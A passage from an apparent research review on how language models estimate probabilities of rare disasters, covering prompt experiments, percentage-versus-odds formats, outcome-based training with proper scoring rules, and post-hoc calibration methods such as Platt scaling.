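In reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends putting probabilities on unique events. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities let others track who has been right about AI progress, and that they complement tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones but doubt that skill at these carries over to forecasting extinction.

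A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, the authors can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but the reader asks whether policies shouldn't also work well if the risk is high. Placing the burden of proof on one side doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on whether it would be worse to restrict AI needlessly or to leave a serious risk unaddressed.

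A similar dispute concerns forecasting tournaments. The risk analyst Nassim Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting research a "masquerade", arguing that it claimed to assess extreme risks with sports-like contests. They worry that slightly better accuracy on ordinary events is worthless if forecasters miss the rare disaster that does most of the damage. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that the tournaments were never meant to assess extreme risks. The organisers deliberately chose questions about events with chances between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefits of their methods may fall towards zero as events become rarer.

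But they also argue that precaution needs probabilities. Society can't prepare fully for every threat, and without some judgment of likelihood, anyone with a frightening story could block a new technology. They ask what an American president would have done differently in late 2019 if early warnings had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. According to Tetlock and colleagues, their critics reply that it may take centuries to learn who is calibrated about such events, and that trying to improve these forecasts distracts from preparing for disasters.

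Tetlock and colleagues are right that a decision still depends on a probability when nobody states one. An official who funds the water supply instead of the dam has implicitly judged one disaster to be more likely or more harmful than the other, and that judgment may also reflect what has been in the news. But this doesn't make a model's estimates reliable enough to decide between them. An assessor can at least check whether the decision would change if each estimate were ten times too high or too low. The choice between the water supply and the dam would change, so finding out how often mining dams have failed is more useful than averaging estimates from more models.

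## Can better prompts and answer formats reduce the error?

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to try to correct a model's estimates. So far, it has made forecasts slightly more accurate at best, and some sensible-sounding instructions have made them worse. No published study appears to have tested whether a prompt reduces availability-style bias. The answer format could matter more. People's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of several hundred thousand when researchers changed how they asked the question, but nobody seems to have run the same test on models.

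### Thirty-eight prompts

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. It used 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench whose answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked for a probability, and the other 37 changed it slightly, for example by telling the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust for the case at hand.

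The table shows how some of these instructions changed the Brier score compared with the control prompt. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Beware of anchoring | +0.001 |
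| Break the event into parts | +0.007 |
| Avoid a bias towards round numbers | +0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

The models' average Brier scores were around 0.22, so the two best instructions improved them by about 5% to 6%. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts tested. Both were significant in a simpler analysis that wrongly treated forecasts on the same question as independent. The harm from the last two instructions was significant in both analyses.

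Warning the models about specific biases didn't help. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that warning people didn't help either, and Merrill and colleagues found that a general warning that a trend might not continue did little to improve most forecasts.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising instructions, added prompts from other sources, and included two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of the 18 new prompts was significantly better than the control. Asking for both a base rate and a frequency improved the score by only 0.004, less than either instruction had alone, so the gains in the first study may have been partly luck.

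Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts less accurate, which is surprising because forecasters should combine base rates with new evidence. The instruction moved forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 19.9 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for the control. But this can't be the whole explanation, since telling the models to reason step by step also moved forecasts further from 50% (17.2 points) without making them less accurate. A likely reason is that Bayes' rule requires numbers for how strongly each piece of evidence favours the event, and in a real forecast the model has to make these up.

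These experiments could not have shown whether a prompt helps with very rare events. If an event's true probability is 0.1%, correcting an estimate of 1% improves the expected Brier score by only about 0.00008, and the standard error of each estimate in the table is almost 70 times as large.

### Do newer models respond better?

All these models are old, and there seems to be no direct replication on the best current ones. Metaculus' *Analysis of automated prompt engineering for forecasting* describes a related test on models from 2025. A program generated 100 prompts for each of three models, repeatedly altering and combining the ones that worked best, and the researchers then tested the top prompts on 230 new questions. On their scale, always answering 50% scores 0. The better of two optimized prompts raised GPT-4.1-nano's score from −6 to 12 and GPT-4.1's from 15 to 22, but neither helped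 DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1's prompts also improved o4-mini's forecasts but not Claude Sonnet 4's.

The test scored agreement with Metaculus's human forecasters because the real outcomes were not yet known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's research, reports that GPT-4.1's optimized prompt later did worse than the original in a live contest, averaging 2.8 points per question compared with 4.7. Prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles also did poorly in both rounds of optimization, though the sample was small.

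Some advice from forecasting contests would make estimates of rare events worse. Among prize-winning systems in fall 2025, those that set a minimum and maximum for their forecasts tended to score higher. These limits protect against confident mistakes on ordinary questions but, like the 5% minimum in Aitchison and colleagues' system, they rule out correct estimates for very rare events.

### Asking for several estimates

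Asking a model for several estimates and averaging them might also help, if the errors cancel out. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this on recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models gave a single probability in one format and five in another, along with a weight for how likely each of the five was to be right.

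One question described Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asked how likely he was to be a long-haul truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, so asking for five numbers barely changed the estimate.

Across the study, the effect depended on the task and the model. Of 45 planned tests in the first stage, 11 confirmed the predicted direction. Only one effect exceeded the minimum size Jhang had decided in advance was worth caring about, and it was an increase in error.

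A later preregistered experiment compared asking for several estimates with asking for several estimates and their weights. Asking for weights raised the error on problems with a correct Bayesian answer by 2.75 percentage points. On questions that presented the same facts in different words, it raised the error by 2.05 points and the gap between the two versions by 3.88 points. When Jhang ignored the weights in the same answers, the results changed by less than 0.1 points, so asking for weights apparently made the models' estimates themselves worse.

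In the same experiment, models made almost no error when they worked through a short calculation instead. This is compatible with Schoenegger and colleagues' result about Bayesian reasoning, because Jhang's problems supplied the numbers. A problem might state that 1% of cases are positive and that a test detects 90% of them, with a false-positive rate of 10%. The probability that a positive result is correct is then 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3%. Models can do this arithmetic, but a forecasting question about an unprecedented catastrophe doesn't come with these numbers.

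Averaging can also overstate small risks. If one of five estimates is 1% and has a weight of 0.1, the weighted average can't be below 0.1%, however low the other four are. That minimum is correct if there is good reason to believe the risk has a one-in-ten chance of being 1%, but it is a serious overestimate if the model included 1% only to vary the list.

### Percentages and odds

The strongest evidence that format matters comes from people. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped organise the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, describes an accompanying survey of several hundred members of the public. Asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then showed the same people eight to ten known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000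 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The medians fell by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million.

Because the researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, we can't separate their effects from this survey. The examples probably mattered a lot. According to the tournament's report, one was the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States, which is close to the medians people then gave. When the researchers removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, so 1 in 15 million isn't necessarily a better estimate than 5%.

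At the time of the interview, nobody had tried this with experts or superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on them because most experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters were more used to working with probabilities.

Comparisons with known risks can help. Karger asked his interviewer for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct answer is about 1 in 50,000. This example covers one person and one question, and Karger says he doesn't know whether such comparisons improve estimates on average.

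Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable because people mostly treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once asked about them. The institute planned to ask people whether a risk was higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning. A reader suggested asking first for the order of magnitude (such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000) and then for a more exact figure. A model could answer the same questions, which would at least keep it from having to choose between 0% and 1%.

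The closest test on models is one of the prompts in Schoenegger and colleagues' second study. It asked for odds, then for two or three related statements, then for new odds if each statement were true, and finally for a number from 0 to 100. It made the Brier score 0.023 worse. But the related statements may have caused this, and the final answer was a percentage, so the result is weak evidence about odds. Their most successful instruction, to say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur, would be a poor choice for catastrophes because, if the answer is a whole number, the lowest estimate above zero is 1%.

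A good test would use four prompts, pairing each answer format (percentages or odds) with examples of either ordinary or very unlikely events. Researchers could try the prompts on risks with known but rarely published rates and see which gave the most accurate estimates. They would also need to compare heavily covered dangers with thinly covered ones, because a format that divides every estimate by 100 would leave an availability-style bias in place.

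The best format for getting an estimate may differ from the best format for reporting it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* explains that people generally see a risk as smaller when it is written as a percentage than as a frequency such as "5 in every 100". They can also mistake 1 in 700 for a greater risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the larger number. A model that reports several risks should therefore use the same denominator for all of them, such as 20 in a million and 500 in a million.

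### A worked example: a month without power

Even without a proven prompt, an assessor can ask a model to show how it reached its estimate and then check each part. Suppose the assessor wants the probability that, in the next ten years, a solar storm will leave at least 100 million people without electricity for a month. Solar storms can send damaging currents through power lines, but no blackout like this has ever happened. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

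The first step is to name several reference classes before discussing any details, and to compute a rate for each. For classes with no recorded events, the example uses Sevilla and Erdil's formula, which gives a chance of *t*/(*T* + *t*) that an event will occur in the next *t* years after *T* years without one.

| Reference class | Assumed record | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Storms as strong as the famous one of 1859 | None in the 167 years since | 10/177, or 5.6% per decade |
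| Blackouts of this size from any cause | None in 70 years of large power grids | 10/80, or 12.5% per decade |
| Weaker solar storms | 200 in 100 years, 2 of which caused a blackout of any size | 1% per storm |

None of these rates is itself an estimate of blackouts caused by solar storms. The first covers only the storm, and the second includes blackouts from every other cause, so the estimate should be lower than the second rate.

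The second step is to split the path to the disaster into stages. Suppose the model estimates a 10% chance that a storm like the one in 1859 destroys many transformers, and a 30% chance that repairs then take more than a month. This gives

0.056 × 0.10 × 0.30 ≈ 0.17%.

A weaker storm could also start a blackout that spreads. If there are 20 such storms per decade, each storm has a 1% chance of causing a blackout, and each blackout has a 0.1% chance of becoming this bad, the second route adds 20 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.02%. The total is 0.19%, or about 1 in 530.

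The third step is to compare the estimate from the stages with a direct estimate of the overall probability. The assessor asks for the direct estimate in a separate conversation, and the model gives 2%, compared with 0.19% from the stages. For 2% to be right, about 35% of storms like the one in 1859 would have to cause the disaster, whereas the stages imply 3%. Averaging the 2% and 0.19% would only hide this disagreement. The assessor can now research the narrower question of how well transformers survive such storms.

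### Where each step can fail

Starting with reference classes has the best support, though the evidence is weak. Schoenegger and colleagues found small gains in their first study, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 40% of the top 15 prize-winning systems calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of winners. But developers who did this may also have been more careful in other ways. Asking for several reference classes instead of one had no clear benefit, so the reason to do it is to see how much the answer depends on which class is chosen.

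A model may favor reference classes and cases that people have written more about. If it lists weaker storms from memory, it may name ten well-known ones, including the two that caused blackouts. The estimated blackout rate is then 20% per storm instead of 1%, because the model has left out 190 storms that nobody wrote much about. The estimate for the second route rises from 0.02% to 0.4%, and the total triples to about 0.57%. The procedure can therefore reintroduce the availability-style bias it was meant to remove, while making the result look more objective than a guess.

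An assessor can try to reduce the bias by taking the cases from a complete catalogue and deciding which ones count before looking at what happened. The assessor can also tell the model to include, alongside famous disasters, classes defined by mechanism, such as transformer failures of any cause. Nobody appears to have tested whether these precautions reduce the bias. They are least useful for hazards that nobody has recorded systematically.

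Supplying a correct base rate doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to start from 50%, the true base rate. Calibration improved modestly, but the models became worse at distinguishing true cases from false ones. Showing a model someone else's estimate is riskier. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), seeing an outside probability improved the models' own Brier score from 0.102 to 0.098, but cut the benefit of combining their forecasts with that probability by 53%. An assessor who wants a second opinion should therefore keep published estimates out of the prompt.

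There is little evidence that splitting an event into stages makes forecasts more accurate. It slightly worsened the scores in Schoenegger and colleagues' test, though not significantly. *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks* reports that a system that divided forecasts into branches improved the Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214, but the test covered only 24 past events, and the confidence interval was consistent with no effect.

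Splitting a route into stages can push the estimate too low. A model asked how long transformer repairs take might answer as if one transformer had broken and a spare were nearby, when the question is about hundreds breaking at once. If it gives that stage a probability of 1% instead of 30%, its estimate for the first route becomes 30 times lower. The number of stages matters too, because ten stages at 50% each multiply to 0.1%, while three multiply to 12.5%. Someone who wants a particular answer can lower the estimate by adding stages or raise it by adding routes.

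The final check requires several runs. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) ran a small Qwen model twice on the same questions, and its forecasts differed by 6 percentage points on average, so a single gap between 0.19% and 2% could easily be noise.

Models are also not very good at resolving contradictions between related forecasts shown in a prompt. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), GPT-5.1 received forecasts on related questions, together with the reasoning behind them, and gave a new probability. This reduced the forecasting error by about 6% and two measures of inconsistency by 18% and 2%, whereas a model trained for the task reduced both measures by more than 80%.

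## Can training reduce the error?

Training a model on the outcomes of past events improves its calibration on ordinary questions, and researchers can also correct its probabilities after it gives them. No published study appears to have measured whether either method reduces availability-style bias. Some common ways of writing the training questions would probably increase it.

### Training on outcomes

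A model's training data doesn't include events that happened after it was collected, so researchers can train the model to forecast those events without waiting for new outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) picked a date, gave the model news from before it, and asked how likely an event was to happen afterwards. A separate program found the outcome in later news. The researchers then scored the forecast with a proper scoring rule and used the score as the model's reward.

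In the usual version, the model answers each question several times, and training compares the rewards. Suppose an event happened, and the model gave it a 10% probability in one attempt and 30% in another. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the attempts receive −0.81 and −0.49. The second reward is 0.16 above their average, so training makes the reasoning that led to it more likely. A single outcome can favor a less accurate probability by chance, but over thousands of questions, accurate probabilities receive the highest total reward.

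Simply rewarding right answers would not have this effect. If an event has a 70% chance, a model that always says yes is right 70% of the time, while one that says yes in 70% of its attempts is right only 58% of the time. Training would therefore favour certainty, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) warns that this kind of reward should make models overconfident.

Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, applied the method to shocks, their term for unusually large monthly rises in an index of supply-chain disruption. They trained OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-120B on 4,972 questions about 25 countries and 88 types of product, using the log score as the reward, and tested it on 452 questions from later months. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies when the forecasts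 are grouped into bins.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 0.143 | 0.174 |
| GPT-OSS-120B after training | 0.079 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 0.130 |
| Always forecasting 14.9% | 0.095 | 0.045 |

The last row shows the scores for a forecast that always gives the rate of shocks in the training questions. Its calibration error is the difference between that rate and the 10.4% rate in the test. This constant forecast beats GPT-5 and the untrained model, and it has a lower calibration error than the trained model. About three quarters of the improvement in the Brier score could therefore have come from learning how common shocks are. The rest reflects skill at telling likely shocks from unlikely ones.

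Learning the base rate is still useful, because the untrained model seems to have focused too much on the news. It mostly summarised striking recent events without explaining how they would affect the index. After training, the share of answers that mentioned a base rate rose from 9% to 50%. But a model can mention a base rate without giving it much weight. In one published example, the trained model calculated a base rate of 16% but gave a final estimate of 30%, while the untrained model's estimate was 20%.

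Shocks that happen in more than a tenth of cases aren't rare, and the researchers left out the worst of the COVID-19 disruption. They also didn't compare products that get a lot of news coverage with those that get little. They have published their test questions, so someone else could make that comparison.

Training on a wider range of events also helps. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a model with 14 billion parameters matched or beat OpenAI's much larger o1 in accuracy, with much better calibration. In *AlphaBet* (2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues used 1,028 events from the betting site Polymarket to train a model to search for evidence and forecast the same event on several dates. On 230 later events, training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the accuracy of its top choice from 41.6% to 50.5%. The Brier scores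 are high because many questions had more than two possible answers. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771.

A forecasting system doesn't yet need such training to be among the best. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the most successful systems in forecasting tournaments had combined ordinary models with specialised ways of gathering information.

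### Training questions that favour reported events

Outcome training teaches a model how often events happen among the questions it sees, which can differ from how often they happen in the world. Suppose an event has a true probability *p*. A question about it enters the training set with probability *a* if it happens and *b* if it doesn't. Among the training questions, the odds of the event are

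*p*/(1 − *p*) × *a*/*b*.

If news coverage affects which questions enter the training set, a proper scoring rule rewards the model for reporting distorted odds. Suppose two dangers each have a 1% chance of happening. Journalists cover the first heavily, so a question about it is 20 times as likely to enter the set if it happens than if it doesn't. A question about the second is only twice as likely to enter if it happens. The model earns the best score by giving the first danger about 17% and the second about 2%. Training would then create an availability-style bias even if the model had none before.

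Some training sets include only questions about events reported in the news. The question-writing instructions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) require each answer to appear word for word in a news article and to concern something that has happened or is happening. The answers are names, places and dates rather than yes or no, so the questions don't directly teach the model how likely a disaster is. But they teach it to expect the kinds of things journalists report. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the same work, found that training directly on questions generated from news made performance worse until the researchers selected the questions more carefully.

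Writing the questions before the outcome is known, as in *Future-as-Label*, removes much of this distortion. But the outcomes still come from news reports. If a mining dam collapses and hardly anyone reports it, the program may drop the question or record that nothing happened, which would lower the model's estimates for dangers that get little coverage. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* takes its questions from betting markets, which avoid some of these problems but cover only events people want to bet on.

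The supply-chain questions are better in this respect because they come from an index that covers the same countries and products every month. For disasters, researchers could similarly ask whether each dam in a national register will fail next year, including the dams nobody has written about.

### Rewards for very small probabilities

Because the Brier score barely separates 1% from 0.1%, a model trained with it as the reward will learn mostly from ordinary questions.

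In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of reward matters. They trained GPT-OSS-120B with five proper scoring rules on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, then tested each version on 965 others. The table leaves out the spherical score, which gave results similar to the Brier score's.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
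|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The two beta rewards come from a family that lets researchers choose which probabilities matter most. If the true chance is *r* and the model says *p*, the expected penalty is

∫ (*q* − *r*) *w*(*q*) d*q*, from *r* to *p*,

where *w*(*q*) is the weight on errors around the probability *q*. For the Brier score, the weight is the same everywhere. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%.

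Beta(2,8) puts little weight on very small probabilities. Its weight is 72*q*(1 − *q*)⁷, which peaks at a probability of 12.5% and falls towards zero as the probability does. It puts less weight on all probabilities below about 1.5% than a Brier score scaled to the same total weight, and at 0.1% it has only 7% of the Brier score's weight. The log score has the weight 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which keeps rising as the probability gets smaller. But the researchers treated every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, so their models got no reward for distinguishing 0.1% from one in a million.

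A technical choice in training can cause a much larger error. Many training procedures divide the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. Ye and colleagues show that this can make a model aim for the wrong probability. For a yes-or-no question, their formula implies that the model is pulled towards odds of

(true odds) × (*σ*ₙₒ/*σ*ᵧₑₛ),

where *σ*ₙₒ and *σ*ᵧₑₛ measure how much the rewards vary between attempts if the answer is no or yes. Suppose the true chance is 1% and the model's attempts are all close to 1%. With a log reward, *σ*ₙₒ is then about 1/99 of *σ*ᵧₑₛ. Training pulls the model towards 0.01%, a hundredth of the correct answer, and the target keeps falling as the model approaches it. In their experiments, dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right. A test of accuracy alone would have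 missed the problem.

Researchers have tried more direct ways to improve other kinds of models' forecasts of extremes. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) cites one study that penalised poor calibration in the tails of wind-speed forecasts, and another that added a component for extreme values to a model that forecasts rare events. Researchers don't seem to have applied either approach to language models' estimates of disasters. Changing the reward can't make up for missing events. Even if all 7,076 training questions had been about events with a 0.1% chance, only about seven of those events would have happened.

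### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Correcting a model's forecasts is cheaper than retraining it, and it works with commercial models whose parameters are secret. The standard method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, *A* and *B*, to forecasts whose outcomes are known. In a common version, the new forecast is

log-odds(new) = *A* × log-odds(old) + *B*.

If a model is overconfident, *A* will be less than 1, which moves its forecasts towards 50%. With *A* = 0.8 and *B* = 0, for example, a forecast of 30% becomes 34%, and a forecast of 0.1% becomes 0.4%. If all the known outcomes came from questions with forecasts between 10% and 90%, the data would not justify quadrupling the smaller risk. To correct forecasts near 0.1%, researchers need many resolved questions with forecasts in that range.

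Platt scaling also can't remove an availability-style bias. It changes all forecasts of 0.1% to the same new number, whether they concern terrorism or dam failures. As long as *A* is positive, it leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so if a model wrongly rates an attack on a water supply as more likely than a dam collapse, it will still do so after the correction.

A correction that takes the question into account could do better. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model that takes both the question and another model's forecast as input. Their Beta-Bernoulli calibrator produces a distribution over the event's possible probabilities and uses its average as the new forecast. They trained it on the outcomes of 7,824 questions and the spread of human forecasters' estimates or market prices. On later questions from the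 same two platforms, it reduced Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.104 to 0.027, compared with 0.034 for Platt scaling.

The calibrator could learn to lower forecasts for heavily covered dangers and raise them for thinly covered ones, but nobody appears to have checked whether it does. Learning from human forecasts could also give it any bias those forecasters share. The researchers restricted the distributions to discourage extreme answers, which is sensible for ordinary questions but could make forecasts too high when the true chance is one in a million.

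*CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to correct the error while the model is making the forecast. The program organises news reports into chains of causes, gives more weight to recent evidence and to causes close to the event, removes chains that largely repeat each other, and combines the result with the model's own estimate. On four sets of questions, the program cut GPT-4o-mini's average calibration error from 0.197 to 0.102, while Platt scaling raised it to 0.256. The published accuracies suggest that each set had only 128 questions. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily show an error of 0.05 by chance.

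Removing repeated chains should help with heavily covered events, because ten articles about the same rumour aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. However, CHAIN also gives a fact more weight when more records report it. This could favour whatever journalists write about most, which may offset some of the benefit of removing repeated chains.

A different approach changes the model's internal activity. Huang and colleagues calculated the average difference in activity between prompts that encouraged a bias and prompts that discouraged it, then subtracted a multiple of that difference while the model was answering. This reduced bias scores by 26% to 32%. But changing the activity in random directions worked almost as well, and the calculated directions had only a 1.6% advantage. When they targeted judgment biases in Alibaba's Qwen model, its performance on other tasks fell by 19 percentage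 points. Since their benchmark doesn't cover availability, these results give little reason to expect the method to correct risk estimates.

### Simulated disasters and different training text

Simulations could supply examples of disasters that have never happened. If researchers run a simulated city 100,000 times, a disaster with a 0.1% chance per run will happen in about 100 runs, which is enough to estimate its probability to within roughly 20% of the true value. They could then reward the language model for matching that probability on a logarithmic scale, where an estimate of 1% instead of 0.1% counts as a large error.

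Researchers have used such simulations to test models' estimates of rare events, but apparently not to train models to estimate them better. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trained small models on real events and on artificial problems, but designed the artificial problems to study the training process.

Making simulated disasters more common would save computing time but could teach a model that disasters are common. If the simulation multiplies the odds of a disaster by 50, anyone using the model's estimated odds has to divide them by 50 first. A simulation also contains only the causes its designers thought of. A model could learn from it that 0.1% is sometimes a better estimate than 1%, but not which real dangers should get the lower estimate.

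Changing the training text would address the slant more directly. Developers already choose how much of each kind of text to include, and experiments with false documents show that added text can shift a model's related estimates. But no published study seems to have changed the coverage of dangers in the training text and then measured the model's risk estimates.

Removing some crime reports from the training data might not reduce the error much. In the earlier example of a model that gives news mentions a tenth of the weight, halving the number of homicide reports would reduce its overestimate of homicide relative to heart disease only from a factor of 1.8 to about 1.7. Adding accurate death rates and examples of how to use them might work better, but only for dangers with recorded rates.

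### Does the improvement carry over?

A model can't learn the right probability of an unprecedented catastrophe from outcomes, because the catastrophe has never happened. If researchers included questions about human extinction in the training set, every answer so far would be no. The model would earn the highest reward by always saying 0%, whether the true yearly risk was one in a million or 1%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that training on outcomes for too long can push forecasts towards 0% or 100% even on ordinary questions. Training can therefore improve estimates of unprecedented catastrophes only if what the model learns from forecasting events that can be scored carries over to them.

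Some evidence suggests that gains from training carry over between similar kinds of questions. The *Future-as-Label* model improved on Metaculus questions as well as on questions written from news. The *AlphaBet* model, which learned from Polymarket, lowered its Brier score from 0.612 to 0.528 on a separate benchmark called FutureX. CHAIN reduced calibration error on clinical trials and golf, which were not among its main test sets.

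But the improvement can easily disappear, as a test by Dai and colleagues shows. They compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and then on 3,208 questions from Kalshi. The table gives the calibration errors, with the version trained on outcomes labeled *Future-as-Label*.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.111 | 0.097 |
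| Trained on outcomes | 0.046 | 0.159 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 |

Training on outcomes more than halved the error on the first two platforms but increased it on Kalshi. The trained model's Brier score there was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. It may have learned how often events happen in one set of questions and applied that rate to another. The calibrator improved forecasts on Kalshi, but Kalshi's questions are far more like those on Polymarket than like a question about human extinction.

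*OpenForecaster*, a post about the models from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, reports that training reduced logical contradictions in long-range forecasts for 2025 to 2028 by 15% on one measure and 4% on another. But contradictions between the probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't rose by 46% and 37% on the same measures. Training also improved calibration on tests of factual and scientific knowledge, but recognizing when an answer to a science question is likely to be wrong is a different skill from estimating the chance of a disaster.

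None of these tests involves a break as large as an unprecedented catastrophe. Xu and colleagues list calibration under changed conditions as a problem for future research on forecasting systems to solve. Post-training made Llama's forecasts of simulated epidemics much worse, so further training of a different kind may not help when a trend breaks.

A more demanding test would leave out a whole class of disaster. Researchers could train a model on questions about floods, industrial accidents and disease outbreaks, but not dam failures, and then check its estimates for dam failures against a complete register. Repeating this with other classes, some heavily covered and some thinly covered, would show whether training had reduced the bias on classes left out of the training questions. This would still differ from estimating an unprecedented catastrophe, because the model would have read about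 past dam failures during pretraining.
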